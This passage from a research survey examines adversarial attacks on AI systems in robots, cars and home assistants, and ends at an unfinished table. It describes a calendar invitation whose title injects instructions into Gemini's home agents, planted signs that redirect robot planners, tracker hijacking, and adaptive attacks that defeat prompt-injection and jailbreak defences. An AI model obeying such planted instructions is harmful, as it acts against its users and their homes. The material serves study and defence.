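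The 67.8% applies to only 59 of the 1,199 available runs. These were the runs in which the robot, when not attacked, either completed the task (10) or failed only at the final placement (49). The original robot didn't use CLIP and was not vulnerable. Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to represent other robots that use it. The simulator also counts a grasp as successful if the robot is close enough, without modelling contact. The result is good evidence that a false label can persist through planning, but weak evidence about how often a real robot would deliver the wrong object.

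### From a calendar invitation to an open window

An attack can also start with a digital message and end in the physical world. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated this on assistants that use Google's Gemini model. The attack on a home has four steps:

1. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks the assistant about upcoming events.
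3. The assistant's calendar agent, a component that reads the calendar, passes the title to the central language model.
4. The victim thanks the assistant, and the central model tells the home-control agent to open the windows, start the boiler or turn on the lights.

Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain by isolating each agent and letting only the central model start another. But the central model received the calendar agent's output, including the attacker's text, and could then start the home-control agent. The attacker's text included an instruction to wait, so the action came after an unrelated reply from the victim.

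The attacker needs the victim's email address and a calendar that accepts the invitation, but no special equipment or knowledge of the model. He acts only once and only digitally, so the attack is not hybrid, although its effect is physical. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) examines a variant that streams video of the victim, and divides it into stages based on what happens inside the assistant. The invitation provides entry, a false role gives the attacker wider powers, the text can return to the assistant whenever the victim asks about the calendar, and the video stream is the final action.

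Nassi and colleagues demonstrated and filmed 14 attack scenarios, using only their own accounts. The films show that the attacks can work on a commercial product, but not how often they succeed. The researchers informed Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop protections. In a statement of 26 June, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said it had accelerated its work on the problems. It had added more requests for user confirmation before sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for prompt injection. Google said it had tested these measures internally and deployed them to all users before publication.

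Asking the user to confirm an action is the most direct protection for a home because it works even if the false instruction has already reached the central model. A person who has only thanked the assistant has reason to refuse when asked to approve opening the windows. Confirmation is much less practical for a car that must decide within a second whether to obey a sign.

### Genuine warnings and planted ones

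As a simple defense, Samarakoon and colleagues used software to find and cover text in the image before the model received it, and no attack succeeded. Telling the model to ignore text in the scene lowered the success rate to 6.7% on GPT-4o and 0.3% on Gemini. Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query lowered the rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. On Qwen, all three methods reduced it to zero.

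These defences don't reduce performance in the test because sorting fruit doesn't require reading. But a robot that fetches medicine has to read the label, and a car has to obey a temporary sign at roadworks. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, call this problem "trust boundary confusion". A sign telling cars to turn right may lead them around a roadblock, direct customers to a car park, or send a car off a cliff. A system fails at the roadblock if it ignores all signs and at the cliff if it obeys them all.

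An April 2026 study tested seven models on image editing and household robot tasks, using images that contained either helpful or misleading text. Helpful text might forbid changes to a copyrighted picture or warn of wet paint, while misleading text might tell a robot to throw away the object it was holding. An attempt counted as a success if the resulting plan was closer to the text in the image than to the user's instruction.

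Their defence makes three separate calls to a model. The first transcribes all text and symbols in the scene. The second compares these with the user's instruction and a set of safety rules, and classifies them as helpful or misleading. The third makes the plan. If the sign is classified as helpful, the planning call follows it and no longer receives the user's instruction. If the sign is classified as misleading, the planning call ignores it and follows the user's instruction.

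The next table shows how often the model followed the text. The percentages appear to come from the 250 image-editing cases, so they are not direct evidence about robots.

| Model | Misleading text, no defence | Misleading text, defence | Helpful text, no defence | Helpful text, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
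| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| InternVL3 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

The defence helped mainly by making the models follow useful text, since most of them had ignored both useful and misleading text. A separate test confirmed that they could read the text, but it rarely changed their plans. The low rates for misleading text do not contradict CHAI, because the setups differed. Chang and colleagues used small white text in a corner of the picture and gave the model an explicit instruction that conflicted with it, whereas CHAI optimised the sign and often left the model to choose what to do.

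Stronger wording raised the success rate of misleading text on GPT-4o to as much as 28.7%. The defence kept the rate at or below 5.3% for all seven kinds of wording, while GPT-4o still followed 81–100% of helpful texts. A filter that removed all embedded instructions blocked every misleading text but also every helpful one. This is good evidence that, at least in image editing, judging each text works better than deleting them all.

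The defence did much worse against invisible noise computed with full access to Qwen. Without protection, the noise produced the attacker's plan in 94.2% of cases. The three-call defence lowered this only to 56.2%, while ordinary JPEG compression lowered it to 3.6%. This attack requires editing the image file, so it is less of a threat to a robot with a secure camera connection.

For robots, Chang and colleagues mostly show individual examples. An unprotected robot arm ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning and moved a toy, while the protected one raised an alert. Words on a nearby artwork made the unprotected system refuse a harmless task that the protected one completed. In a repeat of CHAI's landing task, the defence rejected a sign labelling a crowded roof as safe. These examples show that the method can work outside image editing, but they don't give a success rate.

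The three calls take time, which matters in a moving car. If the second call accepts a planted sign, the third receives the attacker's text without the user's instruction, which might have contradicted it. A single verdict is also poorly suited to a scene with one genuine sign and one false one. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may design text to deceive both the transcription and the judgement, but argue that having to deceive both makes the attack harder, though not impossible.

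False authority is the most difficult case because the defence is meant to let a legitimate prohibition override the user, and Samarakoon and colleagues' most successful notes imitated such prohibitions. Their second check failed mainly on notes that claimed authority or cited safety. Chang and colleagues also list authoritative wording as an open problem. If a planted warning has the same wording as a genuine one, the system needs other evidence, such as a visible hazard or proof of who issued the warning. Burbano and colleagues point out that such proof is practical in a household, where the robot can know who may give it orders, but not on a public street, where a stranger directing traffic may have a good reason to stop the car.

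## Whether the attacks work on complete systems

Most of the success rates so far count wrong outputs from a model, such as a missed stop sign in one video frame or a bad plan that no robot carried out. Such a model failure is dangerous only if it causes a system failure, in which the vehicle or robot takes a wrong action. Several components can prevent this. A tracker can retain objects that the detector briefly misses. Planning software can average its inputs over time, so a false obstacle detected with a confidence of 0.9 in one frame and 0 in the next nine has an average confidence of only 0.09. A separate safety controller can override a bad plan.

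### How a tracker absorbs missed frames

Whether an attack makes a car lose track of an object depends on how many frames in a row the detector misses, not just on the attack's single-frame success rate. Suppose a tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it in five consecutive frames, and an attack hides a stop sign in eight frames out of ten, a single-frame success rate of 80%. If the detector finds the sign in the fifth and tenth frames, it never misses more than four in a row, and the tracker keeps the sign. If it finds the sign only in the ninth and tenth frames, the tracker drops the sign after the fifth.

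If each frame is an independent trial in which the attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least *k* consecutive misses within 2*k* frames is

*p*ᵏ · (1 + *k* · (1 − *p*))

because the block of misses either starts in the first frame or follows a detection at one of *k* later points. With *p* = 0.8 and *k* = 5, the result is 0.328 × 2, or about 66%.

The gap widens with a more patient tracker. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, used recommended settings under which a tracker keeps a missing object for two seconds, or 60 frames at 30 frames a second. Over four seconds, the formula gives these results:

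| Success in a single frame | Chance that the tracker drops the object |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 18% |
| 98% | 65% |
| 99% | 88% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides objects from the detector must succeed in more than 98% of frames to defeat the tracker, which no earlier attack had done. That figure applies if the failures are spread out, but in practice they often cluster, such as at the distance where a sign becomes large enough to read. An attack with a 50% success rate can defeat the tracker if all its successes fall within a single two-second block. Jia and colleagues also note that deployed systems tend to use shorter limits, which give less protection.

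Under the same settings, the tracker accepts a new object after six consecutive detections, or 0.2 seconds. An attacker can therefore add a false object in a tenth of the time needed to erase a real one.

### When a tracking error outlasts the attack

Jia and colleagues also exploited the tracker's memory in an attack they call tracker hijacking. A patch on the back of a car makes the detector miss the car's true box and report a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. Once the patch stops working, the detector reports the car in its true place again, but the tracker now predicts a different position for the car and treats the detection as a new object.

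The attacker looks for the largest shift *δ* that the tracker will still accept:

maximise *M*(*b* + *δ*, *k*) over *δ*, subject to *M*(*b* + *δ*, *k*) ≤ *λ*

Here *b* is the true box, *k* is the car's existing track, and *M* measures the mismatch between a box and the track. *λ* is the largest mismatch at which the tracker still matches a box to the track. The false box must also overlap the patch, because a patch most easily affects detections near it.

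The false track then survives for up to two seconds without further attack. A parked car can seem to pull out in front of the victim, which might brake hard. In the opposite version, the car ahead seems to leave the lane, and the tracker doesn't register the real car until it has been detected in six consecutive frames. At 50 km/h the victim travels less than 3 metres in that time, so this version is dangerous mainly when the two cars are already close together.

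In tests on 20 video clips, the attack needed to fool the detector in only two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly 100% of the time, compared with at most 25% for an ordinary hiding attack. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker's filter gave to new measurements.

Jia and colleagues selected the clips by hand and edited them digitally. They counted an attack as successful when the real object no longer matched any existing track. The tests didn't include a vehicle reacting to the result. They are good evidence that an error can outlast its cause, but they don't show that a patch on a moving car could produce the required false box at the right moment.

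### Stickers against cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, with altered signs that consistently misled a car in real driving. A broader test is needed to show whether such a result holds for other cars, and Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran one on four recent models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. To protect the manufacturers, they say only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

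They chose three sticker attacks that had worked on models other than the one used to design them. RP₂ (2018) is the detector version of the stop-sign stickers described earlier, and the other two are SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them with advice from the original authors. They computed each attack on two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised both signs and each of the others recognised only one, so there were 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign.

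On sunny afternoons, the researchers drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. When the signs had no stickers, the cars displayed all of them.

Two of the 30 combinations succeeded, each in all three runs, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on other models. The earlier rates also predicted the results of individual attacks poorly. FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, never worked on these cars, although its developers had succeeded against an unnamed commercial vehicle. RP₂, with a reported rate of only 18.9%, hid the stop sign from one car when computed on Faster R-CNN. The other success was SIB computed on YOLO, against the same car and sign.

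An attack with a true success rate of 30% would fail three times in a row about a third of the time, so three failures do not show that any one combination never works. But 84 failures in 84 runs make it very unlikely that many of these attacks work often.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too high because they count every car sold by all five possible brands, including the brand they did not test, and assume that all of a brand's models use the same system.

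### What it means for a car to remember a sign

Three of the four car models had what Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization, meaning that they kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed its location. An ordinary tracker drops a sign a few seconds after it disappears. The researchers displayed a sign in view of each stationary car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. The three models still responded as if the sign were there.

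Such a car gets several chances to memorise a sign as it approaches. To hide the sign, an attacker has to succeed every time, while one success is enough to create a false sign:

hiding = *f*₁ · *f*₂ · … · *f*ₘ

creating = 1 − (1 − *f*₁) · (1 − *f*₂) · … · (1 − *f*ₘ)

Here *f* is the attack's success rate at each chance. The number of chances is *m* = *d*/(*v* · *t*), where *d* is the distance at which the car can first detect the sign, *v* is the car's speed, and *t* is the time it needs to memorise the sign. An attack that succeeds half the time at each of five chances hides a sign in 3% of approaches but creates one in 97%.

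Wang and colleagues photographed printed attacks outdoors from up to 30 metres away and applied a version of these formulas to the results. The next table covers attacks in which the attacker knows the target model.

| Hiding attack | Average success in single frames | Estimated success with sign memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ nearly always worked beyond 20 metres but only 10% of the time between 5 and 10 metres, and that low rate at close range makes the whole attack fail. For attacks transferred to six other models, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. By contrast, SIB's version for creating false signs reached an estimated 87.6% against a known model and 64.2% against others, although it had looked weaker than the hiding version when judged by single frames.

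Sign memory thus reverses the order of difficulty found in the road tests of TPatch and L-HAWK, where hiding was the easiest goal. Those tests also reported results from the best 50 or 150 frames. That is a poor measure of hiding from a car with memory, because one detection outside those frames is enough for the car to display the sign.

However, memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the one car they fooled had it. Wang and colleagues call memory a potential major factor and suggest that later studies develop new methods to look for other causes, since outsiders cannot inspect the cars' software. The formulas also treat the chances as independent, although an attack that fails at one distance is more likely to fail just after it.

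The slow driving probably made hiding signs harder than it would be on a road. If a car detects signs at 50 metres and needs one second to memorise them, it gets about 22 chances at 5 mph but fewer than five at 25 mph. For an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance, the formula gives a success rate of 9% at 5 mph and 62% at 25 mph. The tests on the cars also left out false-sign attacks, which memory makes easier. Wang and colleagues list only one earlier false-sign test on an identified commercial car, a single Tesla model.

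### Driving systems without a separate tracker

Some experimental systems use a single neural network to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands, without first listing objects. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) attacked two of these "end-to-end" systems, Transfuser and Interfuser, in closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator.

The researchers used three attacks, none of which required access to the driving system. One imitated the blur that sound causes in a stabilised camera. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and the third made small digital changes that cause detectors to report "ghost" objects. The researchers attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame (about twice a second at 20 frames a second).

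The driving score is

score = percentage of the route completed × penalties for all offences

where each collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and each red light by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but commits one of each scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. The table shows the scores for the stronger version of the ghost attack and the strongest interference.

| Attack | System | Every frame | Every 4th frame | Every 11th frame |
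|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | Transfuser | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| Blur | Interfuser | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Ghost objects | Transfuser | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Ghost objects | Interfuser | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interference | Transfuser | 0.3 | 100 | 21.6 |
| Interference | Interfuser | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100 |

Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Under constant blur, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck. Both systems combine cameras with other sensors that the attacks did not alter, but data from those sensors did not prevent the failures.

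Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller. Even without an attack, the same controller made the car stop so often that it ran out of time. In three of the nine interference tests, Interfuser finished the route without an offence, which was better than its result without an attack. The interference cannot have made it drive better. The scores come from a single route of 1,130 metres, with one score per setting, and small changes in timing can decide whether the car meets another vehicle at a junction.

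The results for constant blur are too extreme to be due to chance, but the differences between the milder attacks may well be due to chance. The simulated attacks also altered all the car's cameras together, while a real attacker using sound would have to disturb each camera.

Sahu and colleagues also designed a detector, named AD2 like the paper. It compares the overlapping views from the left, centre and right cameras, then compares each set of pictures with the previous set. An attack may make these views inconsistent or cause a sudden change over time. The detector labels the current pictures as normal or as one of the three attacks. It made no mistakes on 4,450 test samples from a route not used in training. The best earlier detector, CyberDet, labelled 98.1% correctly and has over 20 times as many parameters as AD2.

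The perfect score is weak evidence about other attacks, since the detector was trained and tested on the same three. A method trained only on normal pictures recognised the blur but could not distinguish the other two attacks from normal driving. The false alarm rate also needs a longer test, because no false alarms in 1,780 normal samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, which would mean about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work and did not connect the detector to the car to see whether a warning would prevent a crash.

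### Overstated attacks or untested systems

One reading of this evidence is that laboratory attacks are less dangerous than they look. Most of the stickers failed on the commercial cars, and hiding attacks probably do worse on a complete system than in single frames because of trackers and sign memory.

The other reading is that complete systems have hardly been tested. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of vehicle perception. Only 7 attack systems that combine several sensors, and some of those manipulate just one sensor. The survey cites four studies that compromise several sensors in a coordinated attack. It counts 15 studies with real-world tests, but only some of them cover a range of weather and light. Its table lists real-world conditions for more than 15 studies, so the count seems to depend on what qualifies as a real-world test. Khan and colleagues also found no study of attacks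 that degrade perception gradually over a long period.

Researchers give practical reasons for these gaps. An attack on several sensors needs expensive, precisely synchronised equipment, and manufacturers rarely let academics inspect the software that combines the sensors' data. Road tests require a closed track and safety drivers. Simulators are cheaper, but the common ones do not model how a laser saturates a camera or how a LiDAR processes false pulses.

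Both readings can be true because they concern different attacks. Published single-frame rates overstate the danger of hiding a sign from a car that stores earlier detections. But the stickers that failed were designed to fool a detector without accounting for that memory, and the tracker hijacking results show how much an attack can gain when its designers take the next component into account. None of these tests on commercial cars combined a physical step with a digital one. The 6.67% figure is therefore good evidence about three older hiding attacks, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that the cars are secure.

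### SABER: a test of military ground vehicles and drones

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is meant to test the combined attacks that academics have mostly left out. The agency's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes the risks to military AI as largely unknown because nobody has practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, programme manager Nathaniel Bastian argues that testers have concentrated too much on the model and should consider the whole chain, from the environment and sensors to the data links.

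SABER's red team combines physical attacks, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which uses radio and other electromagnetic signals. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, says no earlier work had combined all four into one chain. His plan lists eight points of attack, including the training data, the sensors, the feed from sensor to computer, and the model itself. A cyberattack counts only if it makes the AI fail, so switching off a vehicle's computer would be outside the programme.

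The plan covers 24 months in four stages:

1. Four months of preparation.
2. A nine-month exercise against an autonomous ground vehicle, which the red team tries to slow down or stop.
3. A nine-month exercise against a drone with rotors, which the red team tries to keep from completing reconnaissance or strike missions.
4. A final period for writing up the results and methods.

Each exercise has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days. The red team receives different levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and faces several sensors at once. Testing different access levels on the same vehicle could show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge, a comparison that published studies can rarely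 make on a complete system.

The plan measures the red team's effectiveness as

effectiveness = 1/(*a* · *P* + *b* · *T* + *c* · *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. If the weights are equal and *T* and *C* are both 0.5, an attack that halves the ground vehicle's average speed scores 2, and one that cuts it to a fifth of normal scores 2.5. The first experiment sets a baseline, and the targets for the next three are 10%, 20% and 40% above it.

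For the drone, the plan puts the mission failure rate under attack in the numerator of *P*. Taken literally, this would give a more successful attack a lower score, so the formula presumably needs the success rate instead. The measure also combines an attack's damage with its cost and speed. A red team could therefore reach its target by making the same attack cheaper and faster, which is useful to know but does not mean that the vehicle has become easier to stop.

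DARPA expected to start SABER in early November 2025. On that schedule, three of the four ground-vehicle experiments would have taken place by the end of August 2026, and the drone exercise would run until August 2027. The programme page gives no results. SABER is a Secret programme, and DARPA has to approve every publication, so outside researchers may learn little about which combinations of attacks worked.

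## How new attacks change the design and testing of defences

Because DARPA may keep most of SABER's results secret, developers of civilian systems depend largely on published attacks. They can use these attacks to train models to resist them, or to test existing defences.

### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training, which lowered L-HAWK's success rate in the tests described earlier, makes a model learn from attacks on itself. Its standard form, which goes back to a 2018 paper by Madry and colleagues, is

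minimise E[ max *L*(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ] over the parameters of *F*, with the maximum over every *δ* for which ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *x* is a training image with the correct label *y*, *F* is the model, *L* is its loss, E averages over the training data, and *ε* limits the size of the change *δ*. The attacker looks for the permitted change that maximises the loss, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to minimise the loss under that change.

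Suppose a toy model recognises stop signs from two features of a picture, weighted 1 and 2. For one picture of a stop sign, the features are 1 and 0.5, so the score is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. The common loss function log(1 + e^−score) then gives 0.127. If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5, the worst change lowers them to 0.5 and 0. The score falls to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474.

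The software then calculates how each weight affects the loss on the altered picture. Raising the first weight would reduce the loss, but changing the second would have no effect because the attacker has erased the second feature. With a step size of 1, the first weight rises to 1.19 and the second stays at 2, which lowers the loss under attack to 0.440. Ordinary training on the unaltered picture would have raised both weights, whereas adversarial training makes the model rely more on the feature that the attacker can't erase.

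In a real network nobody can calculate the worst change exactly, so the software uses an attack to search for it. The search might use the one-step "fast" method of Kurakin and colleagues or take many small steps. When someone publishes a stronger attack, the developer can substitute it for the old search without changing the rest of the procedure. But a ten-step search makes each training step take roughly eleven times as much computing time.

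The search also has to run again after every update, because the worst change for the old parameters may be harmless to the new ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) draw on a decade of work on image classifiers to conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks, or on weak ones, fails once the attacker adapts. Searching inside the training loop gives meaningful robustness, but only against the kinds of change the search covers.

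Adversarial training is also limited against hybrid attacks that poison the training data. Its formula treats every training label as correct, so the model learns the attacker's label as thoroughly as the correct ones.

### Several kinds of attack at once

A car may face stickers, blur and laser stripes. The developer can train on the average loss over all *n* kinds of attack or on the largest:

average: minimise E[ (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ)/*n* ]

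worst case: minimise E[ max(*L*₁, …, *L*ₙ) ]

*L*₁ is the loss after the most damaging change of the first kind, and so on. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.2 under stickers and 1.8 under blur, while another has 1.1 and 1.2. The first has the lower average (1.0 against 1.15), but an attacker who can choose will use blur, against which the second model is much safer. However, worst-case training counts only the most damaging attack on each picture, so one kind of attack that the model cannot learn to resist may dominate the training.

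Neither formula covers a triggered patch. The patch and the blur that triggers it are almost harmless separately, so a model can have a low loss on each and still fail when they coincide. The developer has to add the combination as a separate kind of attack and search over the patch and the trigger together. Five kinds of change give 31 possible combinations, including each kind by itself, although some are physically impossible.

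Training against one kind of change may give little protection against another. Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues (2025), in *DASH*, attacked image classifiers whose developers had used adversarial training. Such training normally caps the change to the pixels. DASH instead asks how similar the two pictures look. It blends the results of ten existing attacks, feeds the blend into the next round, and adjusts the proportions to minimise

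1.3 × (confidence in the correct label) + (1 − similarity)

where the similarity is 1 for identical pictures. On one classifier trained on small pictures in 100 categories, DASH succeeded in 99.77% of cases on average, compared with 79.14% for an earlier attack of this type.

At least one of the ten attacks has no hard cap on how much it changes a picture, so the finished pictures may lie outside the range of changes that the classifier trained on. The result suggests that this range leaves out many changes that people would barely notice, but it does not refute the classifier's robustness within the range. Nafi and colleagues call their method multi-stage, but every round runs on the attacker's own machine, so it is a single-stage digital attack under the definitions used here.

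Training a model to be robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary inputs, as it did for the detector trained against L-HAWK. Developers have to measure that loss again each time they add another kind of attack to the training.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can look strong in a test just because it disables the attack method used. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification. Pixels of 0.30 and 0.31 both become 0, so a tiny change has no effect on the loss and the gradient is zero. An attack that follows the gradient stops, even though changing a few pixels from 0.49 to 0.51 might change the label. An adaptive attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth curve to calculate gradients, then tests the result against the real defence. Cao and colleagues used the same method for the cells in LiDAR software.

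In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Defence researchers then began to run their own adaptive tests, but often not thoroughly enough. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' designers had tried to run such tests.

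Carlini, a security researcher who has broken many published defences, found the old flaw again in a later group of papers. Every defence in the group merely obstructed the search for an attack, despite the papers' long arguments to the contrary. In 2024 Carlini broke another conference defence and then two successive repairs to it. Changing one line of code was enough to break the second repair.

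### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues brought adaptive testing to language models. They tested 12 defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get round a model's safeguards. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues improved their attacks by repeatedly proposing texts, scoring the target's responses and revising the best texts. The table shows some of the results.

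| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate detector screens the text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a harmless task and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

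Attacks from a standard fixed collection had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the defences in the first row and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Knowing how a defence works can help an attacker evade it. MELON, for example, runs the model twice and raises an alarm if it takes the same action both times, because the instruction must then have come from the outside text. An attacker who knows this can word the text so that it takes effect in only one run.

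Data Sentinel, another of the twelve defences, uses a detector trained with a min-max objective, yet Nasr and colleagues still redirected the model to a different task, which it performed with over 80% accuracy. A min-max objective is therefore not enough by itself to establish robustness. Its guarantee depends on how well the inner search finds the worst-case input, and a search over text can miss far more than a search over small changes to an image.

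Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on tasks close to those in its original paper, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They also assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so their results show that an attack exists but give little indication of the resources a criminal would need. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks for each defence, tested five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent. The new attacks succeeded more often against four of them, but not against the fifth, Progent. System-level defences tended to give the strongest protection. They limit what an agent can do instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack. For a household robot, this would favour a rule that the robot cannot unlock a door because a written note tells it to.

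Measured attack success also depends on the number of attempts allowed. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), one language model attacks another and changes tactics after each reply. The attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 7.9–16.8% of the time within 15 rounds. Pooling three attacking models found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many different successful inputs as the best single model, but took three times as many attempts. A tester who allows only one round could therefore report that a system is almost completely safe when about one in ten attacks would succeed within 15 rounds.

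### AI agents that attack published defences

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason developers skip them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. From 612,495 papers, they selected 211 suitable defences with public code and got the code from 46 papers to run, which gave 51 working implementations. They added 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises.

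The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images within a fixed limit. It breaks a defence if the model's accuracy falls below half of its normal value. The researchers split the work into four steps and counted how many of the 51 real defences one agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got through each step:

1. Run the defence on an image and obtain its output (31).
2. Rewrite it so that gradients can pass through (22).
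3. Carry out a one-step attack (13).
4. Extend this to an attack of many steps (11).

Most of the agents' failures came before the attack itself. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of one programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. This result is therefore not evidence that those defences are secure.

The latest published scores, from July 2025, are higher:

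| Attacker | Teaching exercises | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

Carlini and colleagues emphasise the gap between the columns. Two models that perform almost equally on tidy exercises differ by more than a factor of two on real research code. These figures are over a year old and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly wrote, tested and improved new attack algorithms for language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods. *Claudini* proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

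If that standard spreads, developers could run such a search before publication, and many weak defences would never be published. The same tools would help attackers. They help less with physical attacks, because an agent can test a thousand image files overnight but cannot put up a thousand posters.

### Worn signs as training material

Some researchers justify a new attack by the training data it provides. *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, or AdvWT, is a good test of this argument because it includes real damaged signs. Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator *G* on 2,272 pictures of damaged traffic signs and 2,257 of undamaged ones. The generator adds rust, cracks, dirt or fading to a clean sign *x*, and a list of numbers *s* controls the kind of damage. The attack then solves

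minimise *P*(*y* | *G*(*x*, *s*)) over *s*

where *P* is the classifier's confidence in the correct label *y*. The software starts with random damage, tries 30 variations, keeps the one that lowers the confidence most, and repeats this with larger variations for up to 15 rounds. The attacker has to see the classifier's confidence scores but not its parameters. In digital tests, the attack fooled eight classifiers in an average of 91.4% of cases on one dataset and 93.3% on another.

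Irshad and colleagues then retrained a classifier with such damage added to half of the training images.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset, clean signs | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| First dataset, AdvWT | 4.6% | 50.7% |
| Second dataset, clean signs | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Second dataset, AdvWT | 1.3% | 36.4% |

The training helped considerably, but half or more of the attacks still worked. Unlike the training against L-HAWK, it did not reduce accuracy on clean signs. The small improvement on the first dataset is about nine of its 604 test images, so it could be chance.

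A classifier with ordinary training correctly identified 90.1% of real damaged signs. Training with common distortions such as blur and fog raised this to 93.4%, and training with AdvWT raised it to 95.4%. AdvWT training therefore reduced the error rate from 9.9% to 4.6%, which is a practical benefit even without attacks.

The attack may not explain this result, however. The generator had learned from thousands of photographs of real damage, so it gave the classifier indirect information about damage that the other two versions lacked. Irshad and colleagues did not compare AdvWT with random damage made by the same generator without searching for the worst case. If random damage had also produced 95.4%, the adversarial step would have added nothing.

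The same figures suggest that such attacks do not arise by themselves as signs age. Real damage misled the ordinary classifier about one time in ten, whereas AdvWT's damage did so about nine times in ten. The search finds unusual patterns of damage, which an attacker would have to reproduce on the sign. Irshad and colleagues printed an altered speed limit sign and photographed it indoors and outdoors, but they give only example results and no success rate.

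### Which attacks changed anything

A new attack is more valuable if it leads to a new principle of defence, a better test or a safer product. Few of the attacks described earlier clearly led to any of these.

| Attack | What followed | Result |
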